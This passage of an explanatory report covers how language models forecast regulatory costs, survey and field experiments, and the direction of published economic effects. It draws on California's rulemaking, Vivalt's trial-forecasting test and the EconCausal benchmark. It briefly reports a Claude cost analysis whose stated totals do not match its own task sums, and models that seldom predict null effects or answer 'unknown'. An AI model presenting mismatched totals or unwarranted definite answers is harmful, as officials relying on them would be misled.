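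A Claude answer to the same question about the RAISE Act, which a user published as *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, has a simpler problem. Claude estimated hours for eight tasks, but its totals don't match their sums. The yearly hours add up to 800–1,115, but the stated total is 1,200–1,600. The first-year hours add up to 1,900–2,600, but the stated total is 2,100–2,800. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, and a spreadsheet would prevent them. The task list is still useful, because a critic can see that Claude allowed 200–280 hours a year for dealing with auditors and ask an auditor whether that is reasonable.

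### California's final estimates

California changed its rules before adopting them in July 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* reduced the estimated hours for a risk assessment by 10%, which would bring 120 down to 108, and the estimated number of firms by 2%. It put the ten-year cost of risk assessments at $621 million. That total is close to the recomputed range for the original proposal and about a seventh of Rinehart's lowest total.

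The automated-decision rule changed much more. The agency narrowed it to software that replaces human decision-making and estimated that 5,233 firms would have to comply, 10% of those under the Act. The estimated ten-year cost fell to $448 million. The original estimate had assumed an average of about 30,500 firms, nearly six times as many, whereas Grok's highest estimate of the hours was twice the official maximum. So the total depended more on the number of firms than on the disputed hours. The agency's only stated basis for the 10% was its own "knowledge and expertise", which is no easier to check than a chatbot's guess.

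The agency's estimate of the whole package's ten-year cost fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Most of that cost is for cybersecurity audits, which Rinehart did not test. The agency puts the yearly cost for a typical business at $19,750 in the Final Statement and $20,431 in its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*. Both figures look exact, but they differ slightly.

Nobody can yet check the estimated hours against experience. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess their existing data uses, and the first filings are due in April 2028, according to the law firm BCLP's guide *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* (2026). The filings will include the number of assessments each business carried out, about which Behnke and colleagues made no assumption. Businesses do not have to report the hours, so someone will need to survey them. The survey would measure hours under the final rule,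 which is lighter than the version the chatbots assessed, so for a fair test the models would have to estimate hours from the final text before the survey results came out.

The Commerce Department had already collected answers to a similar mandatory survey from major AI developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note on the proposal, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. It would have been quicker for the department to ask those companies how long their answers took.

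Better estimates of the hours might not have changed California's decision. The agency expects the package to bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, almost sixty times its costs, so the estimated benefits would far exceed the costs even if the costs were ten times higher. The benefit estimate, which is based on avoided cybercrime, deserves more suspicion than the hours. The agency expects $111 billion of the benefits in the tenth year. Behnke and colleagues report that nationwide losses in complaints to the FBI came to $37.4 billion over the five years from 2019 to 2023. Unreported crime and future growth could account for some of the gap. But the agency also raised its ten-year benefit estimate from $186 billion to $282 billion while it was loosening the rules and phasing in the audits more slowly. Rinehart did not ask the chatbots how much cybercrime the rules would prevent.

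## Predicting survey and field experiments

Rinehart could not score the chatbots' estimates of hours because nobody knows how long firms will take. Experiments avoid this problem because they produce a measured result to compare with a model's prediction. Researchers randomly assign people to different conditions and measure the difference in outcomes, which is the treatment effect.

### Simulated respondents

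*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer, *Nature*, 2026) reports a large test of this kind. It uses 70 survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. All 70 used nationally representative samples of Americans and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly recorded their plans in advance. Together, the experiments cover 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants.

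Ashokkumar and colleagues did not ask GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, how large each effect would be. They gave it a description of an imaginary American, the text that one experimental group had read and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They did this for a representative set of imaginary people under each condition and then subtracted:

Predicted effect = average simulated answer with the treatment − average simulated answer without it

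Suppose an experiment tests whether an article about new jobs raises support for a carbon tax, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If the simulated people average 46 without the article and 52 with it, the predicted effect is 6 points.

The subtraction removes errors that affect both averages equally. If the simulated Americans all overstate support for the tax by 10 points, the error cancels. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, compare simulated people with volunteers recruited cheaply online. Such volunteers differ from the general population, but experiments on them often find similar treatment effects. The subtraction doesn't help if the simulated people react too strongly to the article itself.

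The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Leakage does not seem to explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public by GPT-4's training cutoff. It was also high for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download. An agency that has to defend its numbers later can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model like GPT-4 without notice.

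GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. Bickley also notes that accuracy was generally good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples, which may be a problem when estimating who gains and who loses from a policy.

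An earlier test on a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions had a similar result. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. Accuracy figures therefore apply only to the model tested. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is the working paper that preceded the Nature article. Its public demonstration runs on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, so an official who tried it would not be using the model that produced the headline results.

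### Why a high correlation can go with the wrong size

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation could not reveal this, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. A measure that does respond to size is skill, which compares a forecaster with someone who always predicts no effect:

Skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts) / (mean squared error of always predicting zero)

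If every forecast is exactly twice the true effect τ, the correlation between forecasts and true effects is 1. But each forecast misses by 2τ − τ = τ, as much as a forecast of zero would, so the skill is 0.

GPT-4's results were close to this case. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the released predictions for 156 comparisons that the original experimenters had hypothesised about. The correlation was 0.81, but the skill was only 0.10. Multiplying each experiment's predictions by a correction factor calculated from the other experiments raised the skill to 0.66. The two skill figures imply that the best multiplier was about 0.52, which fits the finding that GPT-4 predicted effects roughly twice their actual size. DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest the same kind of correction for human forecasters.

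Even after the correction, a prediction can look better than it is. Shao and colleagues counted a prediction as a match if the 90% interval for its error lay entirely between -0.20 and 0.20 SD. This margin is generous, since the tutoring programme in the first section had a total effect of 0.20 SD. GPT-4's uncorrected predictions matched in 58 of the 156 comparisons. In 42 of those 58, a forecast of zero would also have matched, because the true effects were small and well measured. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the content of the treatments, because a simulation that ignored the treatment would have produced only about 1.6 such matches by luck. Most of GPT-4's matches, however, did not depend on its responding to that content.

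At a tighter margin of 0.10 SD, 63% of the human experiments' comparisons were too imprecise for any independent prediction to count as a match, however accurate. Shao and colleagues calculate that an experiment with two equal groups needs about 540 people in each to test at that margin, compared with 136 at 0.20 SD.

### What doubled effects do to a net benefit

Overstated effects can make a bad policy look worthwhile, and they can also lead an official to choose the wrong policy from several. Suppose three campaigns aim to raise vaccination among a million people, and each extra vaccination is worth $50. A model predicts increases of 6, 4 and 2 percentage points, but the true increases are 3, 2 and 1.

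| Campaign | Cost | Predicted benefit | Predicted net benefit | True benefit | True net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.4m | $3.0m | +$1.6m | $1.5m | +$0.1m |
| B | $0.7m | $2.0m | +$1.3m | $1.0m | +$0.3m |
| C | $0.6m | $1.0m | +$0.4m | $0.5m | −$0.1m |

The model ranks the three effects correctly, and its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the true effects. An official who relied on it would still pick A, although B is worth three times as much, and might also fund C, which loses money. A looks best because doubling the effects favours the expensive campaign with the largest effect. If all three campaigns cost the same, the ranking by net benefit would be right.

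Some researchers therefore propose using simulations to rank interventions rather than to estimate the size of their effects. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, caution that such rankings are coarser than they look, because a model may reliably separate a strong treatment from a useless one but fail to reliably rank two similar ones.

### Whether the correction carries over

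Halving the predictions works only if the next model also doubles the effects on the next question. Two experiments that Shao and colleagues re-ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, suggest that it may not. In one, 4,003 Americans either did or did not read that 79% of the country thinks people should try to fight global warming. The message raised real respondents' intentions to speak up about the subject by 0.007 SD and those of Claude's simulated respondents by 0.028 SD, a difference of only 0.021 SD. In the other experiment, conducted in 11 countries, the real effect on intentions to discuss climate change was 0.031 SD, and Claude predicted 0.040 SD.

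The message did change what real respondents believed about other people's views, by 0.351 SD. Claude predicted 0.065 SD, less than a fifth of the true effect, and halving that prediction would have increased the error. Shao and colleagues singled out this result after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered tests. But all five models that answered the question underestimated the effect, predicting between −0.075 and 0.197 SD.

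Survey outcomes can also be a poor guide to a policy's benefits. In this experiment, the real message changed beliefs a good deal but intentions hardly at all, and a policy would have to change behaviour as well. An analyst who inferred the policy's benefits from the change in beliefs would overstate them even with a perfect forecast of the survey results.

Predictions from simulated groups can be further off. In one experiment with human participants, five-person teams had to pool 30 facts scattered among them, and an AI facilitator raised the number they mentioned by 2.9. When Shao and colleagues simulated the discussions, the facilitator's predicted effect was 1.4 more facts with Qwen, 1.0 more with Claude and 1.8 fewer with Mistral. Claude's simulated teams already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without a facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.8, less than the human teams did. If simulated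 people already do what a policy is meant to encourage, the simulation will show little benefit from the policy.

Zhu and colleagues had better results when they asked only about the direction of effects. They used GPT-4o to re-run three experiments on foreign-policy judgement, including one on whether people accept riskier policies when a choice is described in terms of lives lost. In all three experiments on individuals, the simulations matched the human results on whether there was a significant effect and on its direction. For groups, the direction matched in five of six comparisons. Leakage may have helped, because the original results date from 2022, before GPT-4o's training cutoff. Adding the simulated answers to a small, unrepresentative human sample sometimes improved the estimate of the effect, so simulations may be useful even when the effect sizes they predict can't be trusted.

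More training may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models further on individual responses from 210 past experiments, and the simulated respondents became more accurate. An agency would need similar records for its own kind of policy, and few agencies have them.

### Studies of many treatments at once

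Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments for the same goal. The 606 effects included both questionnaire answers and people's behavior in the field. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than they had for the survey experiments, but the correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

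One likely reason is that treatments aimed at the same goal tend to have similar effects. If a forecaster's errors are unrelated to the true effects, the correlation is:

r = S / √(S² + E²)

S is the standard deviation of the true effects, and E is the standard deviation of the forecaster's errors. When E is 0.05 and S is 0.08, the correlation r is 0.85. If the effects are more alike and S is 0.03, r drops to 0.51, even though the forecaster is just as accurate. Field outcomes may also be harder to predict, because a simulated person can report an intention but cannot forget an appointment or miss a bus.

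The megastudies are closer to the choices officials face than the main archive is. A health department choosing among twenty reminder letters is comparing similar options, and a correlation from a mixed collection of survey experiments will overstate how well a model can do this.

### Field experiments from economics journals

In a field experiment, researchers change something in people's ordinary lives, for example by offering some families a housing voucher, and then measure outcomes such as employment. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024.

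The researchers first had Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, extract each experiment's design and conclusions from the published paper. For each conclusion, Claude also wrote one version with the direction reversed and one with no relationship. For example, if the paper found that vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that the two are unrelated. A GPT model then read the design and picked one of the three versions, and the researchers repeated each question 20 times. They discarded 377 of Claude's extractions that were incomprehensible or did not appear in the paper, leaving a final sample of 1,261 conclusions.

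GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when prompted to list the decisive factors first, and 75% without that step. With it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 68%. Random guessing would score 33%, but that baseline is probably too low. Journals tend to publish experiments that found a relationship, so someone who ruled out "no relationship" and guessed could score closer to 50%. Regulators cannot rule out that answer so easily. In the survey archive, 93 of the 156 comparisons that Shao and colleagues examined had no statistically significant effect.

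GPT-4o was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so its errors were far from random. An official who asked it the same question 20 times would learn how consistent the model is, but would get no warning of these errors.

Chen and colleagues labelled each conclusion's topic and tone to find the source of the failures. They conclude that the models have trouble with complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Topic alone made no significant difference, but combinations of topic and tone sometimes did. When the tone was positive, the models got conclusions about ethnicity right more often and conclusions about ethical dilemmas right less often.

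The evidence for this pattern is weak. For the version of GPT-4o that scored 78%, topic and tone together explained under 2% of the variation in accuracy, and the overall relationship was not statistically significant. An agency could not use topic and tone to tell which of its questions fall into the 18%.

Leakage is harder to rule out here than in the survey archive. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023 and that its accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024. But economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal accepts them, so the training data could include the results of a 2024 article.

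The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than a regulator's. The true finding is always among the options, and the prompt names the outcome that turned out to matter. A regulator has to work out which outcomes a rule will affect, including unintended ones. Chen and colleagues also rewrote the 86 conclusions that contained exact numbers, so that "Job training increases income by 30%" became "Job training increases income." A correct choice would get the same credit whether a programme raised incomes by 30% or 0.3%, although only the first might be worth its cost. Vivalt asked newer models to predict the size of the effect, giving them the plans of economic trials whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

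## Forecasting economic trials before their results appear

Vivalt's test, in a paper revised in November 2026, is closer to a regulator's task than simulated survey answers or multiple-choice questions are. It covers 1,459 questions from 36 papers on subjects such as job-search help, maths tutoring and news subscriptions.

### How the test works

Vivalt selected studies whose results first appeared in 2026 and took their preregistered plans from the American Economic Association's trial registry and the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers in many fields post their plans. Each plan describes a study's treatment, participants and outcomes.

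Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read the study plans and wrote forecasting questions. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, checked the questions for duplicates and unclear wording. Neither model had the results. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something. Each forecasting model received the study plan, the questions and instructions about units, but had no web search or other tools. It returned an average forecast and several percentiles, including the 10th and the 90th.

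Vivalt converted the forecasts and results to standard deviation (SD) units. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs with probability p, the SD is √(p(1 − p)). If 20% of visitors buy something without the offer, the SD is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so an increase of 2 percentage points is 0.05 SD.

In the October draft of the paper, the models wrote 9,922 questions about 44 papers, but only 889 had a usable standardized result and could be scored, mainly because the published papers had no single number matching the others. The test therefore leaves out many effects that the plans suggested but the papers did not report.

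Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, so its score comes from 862 questions in 21 papers released since May. Vivalt could score GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, on all 1,459 questions.

### How close the forecasts came

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD and its mean error was 0.098 SD. The table shows the mean squared error for all six models and two simple benchmarks. The first benchmark predicts that each paper's effects will equal the average effect in the other papers, and the second always predicts zero.

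| Forecaster | Papers since January (36) | Since February (32) | Since May (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 0.021 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.086 | 0.054 | 0.040 |

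Every model beat both benchmarks in every period. Astra's skill was about 0.47. GPT-4's uncorrected simulations scored 0.10 on the same measure, although the two tests used different kinds of studies. Astra's improvement over always predicting zero looks smaller in the original units, with a root mean squared error of 0.15 SD compared with 0.20 SD.

Vivalt also grouped the forecasts by size and found that the average forecast in each group was fairly close to that group's average result. The human forecasters whom DellaVigna and Vivalt studied overestimated effects on average, and GPT-4's simulated respondents produced effects roughly twice as large as the measured ones. Simulated trial participants can be much less accurate than that. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), four models with extra training estimated the effect of a Swedish vaccination payment at 45, 20,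 8 and −5 percentage points, when the measured effect was 4.7.

The averages give every paper equal weight, although some papers have far more questions than others. Two papers, on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and on admissions to American nursing homes, account for 594 of Astra's 862 questions but less than a tenth of its score. Four papers with one question each account for almost a fifth of the score. If every question counts equally instead, Astra's mean squared error is 0.0162, compared with 0.0255 for always predicting zero, and its skill falls to about 0.36.

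A sample of 21 papers is also too small to rank the best models. The October draft scored 339 questions from 20 papers released since May, and Astra's error was 0.022 to Claude Opus 4.6's 0.035. The November revision more than doubled the number of questions, and Opus 4.6's error fell to 0.023, almost the same as Astra's. An agency that had chosen Astra based on the October figures would have gained little accuracy.

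Some of the remaining error comes from the trials. A trial's published result is the true effect plus sampling error, which depends on which people happened to be in each group. If a trial has a standard error of 0.05 SD, a forecaster who knew the true effect exactly would still typically miss the published result by about that much. On average:

(forecast − published result)² = (forecast − true effect)² + (standard error)²

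Vivalt therefore subtracted the squared standard errors for the results that had them. Counting each question equally, Astra's error on these 538 questions was 0.0092, against 0.0214 for always predicting zero, which is a skill of 0.57. This measure is better for a regulator, who needs to know the true effect rather than what a particular trial will report.

The most relevant comparison is with the older method, which assumes that a policy will have the same effect as similar policies elsewhere. Vivalt tested that method on development programmes with larger effects, which produced larger errors. After Vivalt scaled them to match the 2026 results, the older method had a mean squared error of 0.035, and Astra's was 40% lower. With so few papers, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The evidence is somewhat stronger for the papers released since February, on which four of the five models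 beat the older method by a statistically significant margin.

A more careful analyst could narrow the gap by adjusting for differences between the past studies, such as where they took place. Vivalt calculates that matching Astra would require explaining at least 40% of the variation in true effects between studies. In the older data, the single most useful characteristic typically explained about 10%.

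### Whether the models already knew the answers

A knowledge cutoff does not rule out leakage, so Vivalt used language models to search for earlier disclosures of results in companion papers, seminar abstracts, slides, CVs and news stories, and dropped every paper that had any. Vivalt even excluded a paper on risk scores in child-protection investigations because one of its authors had described a finding in the media that might have come from the experiment.

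While forecasting, the models had to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the 39 papers that passed the search but did report some for papers Vivalt had excluded, so asking them can catch at least some leakage. Vivalt then removed each model's most accurately forecast papers one by one, since those are the most likely to have leaked. Even with about half the papers removed, every model still beat the average-of-other-papers benchmark on the rest.

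GPT-5.1's training data ended 15 months before the first of these results appeared, yet its error on the full set of papers was about half that of the average-of-other-papers benchmark. That advantage nearly disappeared on the papers released since February when every question counted equally, with GPT-5.1's error at 0.0318 and the benchmark's at 0.0320.

Models can also find clues in the plans themselves. The nursing-home plan reports a small pilot study from July 2024, which found racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three measures of how homes responded. A forecaster may fairly use such numbers, but a regulator will seldom have a pilot of its rule. Excluding the papers that included pilot findings leaves only 251 of Astra's 862 questions. Its error on those was 0.023, against 0.038 for the average of the other papers, so the pilots don't explain its advantage.

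GPT-4o's forecast for the Swedish vaccination trial may be an example of leakage. The model predicted an effect of 4.2 percentage points, which matched the published estimate, but the effect was 4.7 points in the data that the researchers had set aside for testing.

### Stated uncertainty and repeated answers

For five of the models, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained the actual result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is consistent with the intended 80% given the number of papers. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, since its range contained the result only 65.3% of the time.

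When Vivalt sorted the questions into five groups by the width of the models' ranges, errors were generally larger in the groups with wider ranges. An agency with fifty forecasts and money for three trials could use the widths to choose what to test, starting with forecasts whose ranges include both a net gain and a net loss. A well-calibrated range also gives an agency more information than most past official estimates, which often gave a single figure.

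The ranges describe the result that a trial will report, so they include sampling error and are somewhat too wide for the treatment's true effect in that trial. An upper percentile can also be high merely because a small study will produce a noisy estimate. Vivalt considers choosing policies by their potential instead of their average forecast, but this noise complicates that approach. Selecting the top 10% by the 90th percentile would replace 21% to 40% of the choices, depending on the model, and some of the replacements could be selected only because their studies are small.

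The models usually gave nearly the same forecasts when asked again. Between two identical requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by an average of 0.011 SD, with a correlation of 0.99, and GPT-5.1's changed by 0.040 SD, with a correlation of 0.90. Astra's average change was a fifth of its median error, so most of the error would recur each time. Similarly, GPT-4o got some conclusions wrong nearly every time in Chen and colleagues' test.

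### What a typical miss costs

Suppose a city is considering a training programme that costs $1,500 per person. Earnings among the people it would serve have a standard deviation (SD) of $20,000, and a model forecasts a gain of 0.10 SD, or $2,000, in the following year. The programme seems to have a net benefit of $500 per person, and it breaks even if the true gain is 0.075 SD.

A median-sized miss is 0.053 × $20,000 = $1,060. Errors of different sizes would change the result as follows:

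| Size of the miss | True gain if the forecast was too high | Net result | True gain if the forecast was too low | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | +$500 | $2,000 | +$500 |
| Median (0.053 SD) | $940 | −$560 | $3,060 | +$1,560 |
| Mean (0.098 SD) | $40 | −$1,460 | $3,960 | +$2,460 |

The programme would lose money if the forecast were just 0.025 SD too high, and half of Astra's misses were more than twice that size. Part of each miss is sampling error in the trial, so the forecast is probably closer to the true effect than the table suggests, but it is still not accurate enough to settle a decision this close. If the programme cost $300, it would gain $640 even if the forecast were too high by the median miss, and it would lose money only if the forecast were far too high.

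The choice of model could also change the decision. Astra's answers to two identical requests differ by the equivalent of $212 on average here, compared with $796 for GPT-5.1. Because $796 is more than the expected net gain, a city that asked GPT-5.1 twice could get one answer in favour of the programme and one against it.

Even a perfect forecast of next year's earnings would leave out how long the gain lasts. If the true gain is $940 and it continues for a second year, the two years are worth $940 + $940/1.03 ≈ $1,853 at a 3% discount rate. The programme then gains about $353 per person, instead of losing $560 when only the first year is counted. Trials usually measure outcomes over a fixed period, but a cost-benefit analysis has to cover every year in which the policy has an effect.

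### From trials to rules

Almost all of the 36 papers report randomized trials with detailed plans, and Vivalt acknowledges that such studies may be the easiest to forecast. The models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions. A proposed regulation may run to hundreds of pages, but it rarely specifies which outcome to measure, among whom and when. An agency that wanted a good forecast would have to specify those details first. The test also covers only treatment effects, so it doesn't show how well models estimate compliance hours, which Rinehart asked chatbots to do.

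An average error in SDs is also a poor guide to accuracy on rare outcomes, which safety rules often target. In the safety rule from the first section, each worker has a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying on the job in a year, so the SD is √(0.0002 × 0.9998) ≈ 0.014. Cutting that risk by 25% changes it by 0.0035 SD, so an error of 0.053 SD would be 15 times as large as the effect. A sensible model would not miss by that much, because the risk cannot fall below zero. But Astra's average score doesn't show whether it could distinguish a 25% cut from a 15% cut, a difference of about 0.0014 SD that determines whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs.

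A trial usually affects a limited number of people, while a rule can change a whole market. Graduates of the training programme might get better jobs partly by beating untrained applicants to them. If a third of the $2,000 gain came at other workers' expense, the city as a whole would gain only $1,333 per trainee, less than the programme costs. A model could therefore predict the trial's result perfectly and still lead the city to the wrong decision. Compliance can cause a similar gap, as it did with OSHA's coke oven standard, because a trial's organisers usually make sure people receive the treatment and a regulator often cannot.

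Two studies in the sample were not randomized, and both concern real policies. One, *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026), covers limits on buying sugary drinks with SNAP, the US food aid programme once called food stamps. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in places with a policy to the change in places without it. In the first ten states to impose limits, SNAP households' purchases of the excluded drinks fell by 12.4% over the first half of 2026.

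Vivalt shows the errors for individual papers only in a chart, but a robustness check allows a rough calculation. Removing the SNAP study raises Astra's mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.022, so its error on that study's 14 questions must have been lower than usual, at most about 0.017. But the error from always predicting zero was also lower than usual, at most about 0.02 compared with 0.040 across all 21 papers. The study's effects were therefore small in SD units, and Astra's low error is only weak evidence that it can forecast the effects of a rule.

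Trials were a poor guide to this policy. Two earlier experiments, each with 200–300 households, restricted what people could buy with a benefit resembling SNAP. One found no significant effect on consumption of sugary drinks, and the other found a 40% reduction. A model that had predicted the second trial perfectly would have overstated the effect of the real policy more than threefold. Two economic models of grocery demand came closer, predicting reductions of 15% and 22%. Before the policy's results came out, 336 researchers in economics and public health gave widely varying predictions, with 29% expecting no effect and 12% expecting a reduction of at least 25%.

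The real policy also had features that a small trial would miss. In states that excluded only certain drinks, households replaced up to 39% of the lost calories with other sugary drinks and fruit juice. In late June 2026, a court overturned the federal permission for the limits in three of the ten states.

Allcott and colleagues first estimated that excluding all sugary drinks nationwide would bring benefits of about $1.1 billion a year. This calculation, which they describe as "more speculative" than their estimate of the change in purchases, depends on outside studies of how sugary drinks affect weight, diabetes and health spending. In a revised version, they put the benefits at $800 million in lower public health costs and $340 million in gains to consumers, then subtracted $430–660 million for the stigma that recipients feel, leaving a net benefit of $480–710 million. Leaving out stigma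 would inflate the net benefit by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, even if the forecast of drink purchases were exactly right.

The other nonrandomized study concerns schools that lock students' phones in pouches for the day. Its 35 questions don't count toward Astra's score because they fall outside the model's evaluation period. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found an average effect on test scores close to zero and could rule out gains larger than about 0.008 SD. Astra's median error across all its questions is more than six times that limit, so a forecast with that much error would be too imprecise to distinguish a ban with no benefit from one with a modest benefit.

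Enforcement was also imperfect. Teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%, so a forecast that assumed full compliance would describe a stricter policy than the one schools had. Students' well-being fell by about 0.2 SD in the year a school adopted the phone pouches, but by the second year after that it was 0.16 SD higher than it would have been without them. An accurate forecast for the adoption year would therefore have had the wrong sign if applied to the later year.

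## Predicting the direction of published economic effects

Economists often study a policy after it takes effect instead of running a trial. Such studies are closer to a regulator's situation than most of Vivalt's sample. EconCausal, a set of test questions for language models, draws on both these studies and randomized trials. Its questions cover only the direction of an effect, not its size. Lee, Park and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in *Benchmarking LLM Causal Reasoning with Scientifically Validated Relationships* and have since rebuilt it. It now has 10,490 treatment-outcome pairs from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals.

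### What the models have to answer

Each question names a treatment and an outcome and describes the study's setting in up to 100 words. One question concerns the effect of higher government spending on total output in the United States. The description gives the years and the data, and mentions that the government borrowed to pay for the spending. The model then chooses one of four answers:

- **Positive:** the treatment raises the outcome by a statistically significant amount.
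- **Negative:** the treatment lowers the outcome by a statistically significant amount.
- **Null:** the study found no statistically significant effect.
- **Mixed:** the effect differs between groups or between ways of analysing the data.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answered "positive" when asked the spending question. A question about a minimum-wage increase and teenage employment would take the same form. China's rural land reform of 1978–84 is an example of a mixed result because its effect on child mortality varied with the child's sex and the make-up of the family.

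### Results by type of effect

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from Google, did best, answering about 84% of the economics questions correctly. The average for all 19 models was 69%, only about 12 points above the 57% a model would score by always answering "positive". Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 57% by giving that answer almost every time.

The averages also hide large differences between the four types of result:

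| Published result | Right answers, economics | Right answers, finance | Average over all four sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80.3% | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| Negative | 66.2% | 64.5% | 64.0% |
| Mixed | 13.7% | 24.9% | 35.2% |
| Null | 18.1% | 10.0% | 19.2% |

The last column includes two more sets of questions, which also gave the models the result of a related study. Choosing randomly among the four answers would identify 25% of the null results, so the average model did worse than chance on them.

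Accuracy was 74% in law and economics, 73% in agriculture and natural resources, and 69% in health, education and welfare. Lee and colleagues suggest that models do better in fields with concrete, well-documented mechanisms than in abstract ones such as quantitative methods, where accuracy was 62%.

Scores also depend on how researchers build the questions. GPT-5 mini got 35.2% right on the first version of the benchmark, where the best of eight models got 57.6%, and it gets about 70% on the current version. Most questions in the first version asked whether a stated finding was true, without describing the setting, and Lee and colleagues had removed every question that three small models all answered correctly.

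### Why null effects matter most

If the safety rule from the first section did not reduce deaths, its net cost would be the full $24 million a year that firms spend on it. One purpose of a cost-benefit analysis is to identify ineffective rules before a government adopts them, and the models are weakest at this.

Suppose an agency is considering 100 rules, of which 60 would work and 40 would do nothing. A model with the average scores for economics would correctly label about 48 of the 60 as positive and give wrong answers for about 33 of the 40. If two-thirds of those wrong answers are "positive", the model labels 70 rules as positive, of which 22 do nothing. A rule labelled positive then has a 69% chance of working, compared with 60% for all 100 rules. If the agency adopts the 70 rules and each of the 22 costs $24 million a year, it would impose $528 million a year in costs for no benefit.

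A model's confidence may not reveal these errors. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Lee and colleagues compared the probability that GPT-4o assigned to its answers with how often it was right. The two were fairly close for positive and negative effects, but for null results in finance the gap was about 84 percentage points. In another test, the researchers removed the description of the setting and let GPT-4o answer "unknown", which it seldom did. An official who forgot to describe the industry a rule covers would probably still have got a definite answer from GPT-4o.

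Language models rarely predict null effects in other fields too. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for research puzzles from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The papers' authors had proposed that an expected effect was absent in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, none of the models did.

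Bao and colleagues suggest that models propose few null hypotheses partly because of their training data, since scientists publish positive findings far more readily than null ones. The later training that makes models agreeable to users is another possible cause, but models without it did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The study supports the EconCausal finding only indirectly, because proposing a hypothesis is a different task from predicting a result.

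Asking a model for the size of an effect may work better than asking only for its direction. Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction right on 73% of the economics questions in this test, and in Vivalt's test on mostly randomized trials it had not seen, its forecasts were more accurate than always predicting zero. An official can see from a forecast of 0.01 SD that a rule is expected to do very little, but could not learn this from the label "positive".

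### Predicting one study from another

Agencies often rely on a study of a similar policy elsewhere, but the effect may change with the setting. Lee and colleagues give the example of the minimum wage, whose effect may depend on existing wages, how many employers comply and how much competition they face.

To test whether models allow for this, the researchers matched 415 questions with a related study of the same or a comparable treatment and outcome. They showed each model the related study's setting and result, then asked about the new case. The models' accuracy averaged 74.8% overall. When the two results agreed, the models were right about 88% of the time. In the 124 pairs where the results differed, average accuracy fell to 44.3%, 11.5 points lower than without the example. An official does not know in advance whether a past study will agree with the new case, so the overall average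 is a poor measure of how well a model adapts evidence to a new setting.

The researchers then replaced the results of the related studies with false ones. For each pair, they gave the models each of the three wrong answers in turn.

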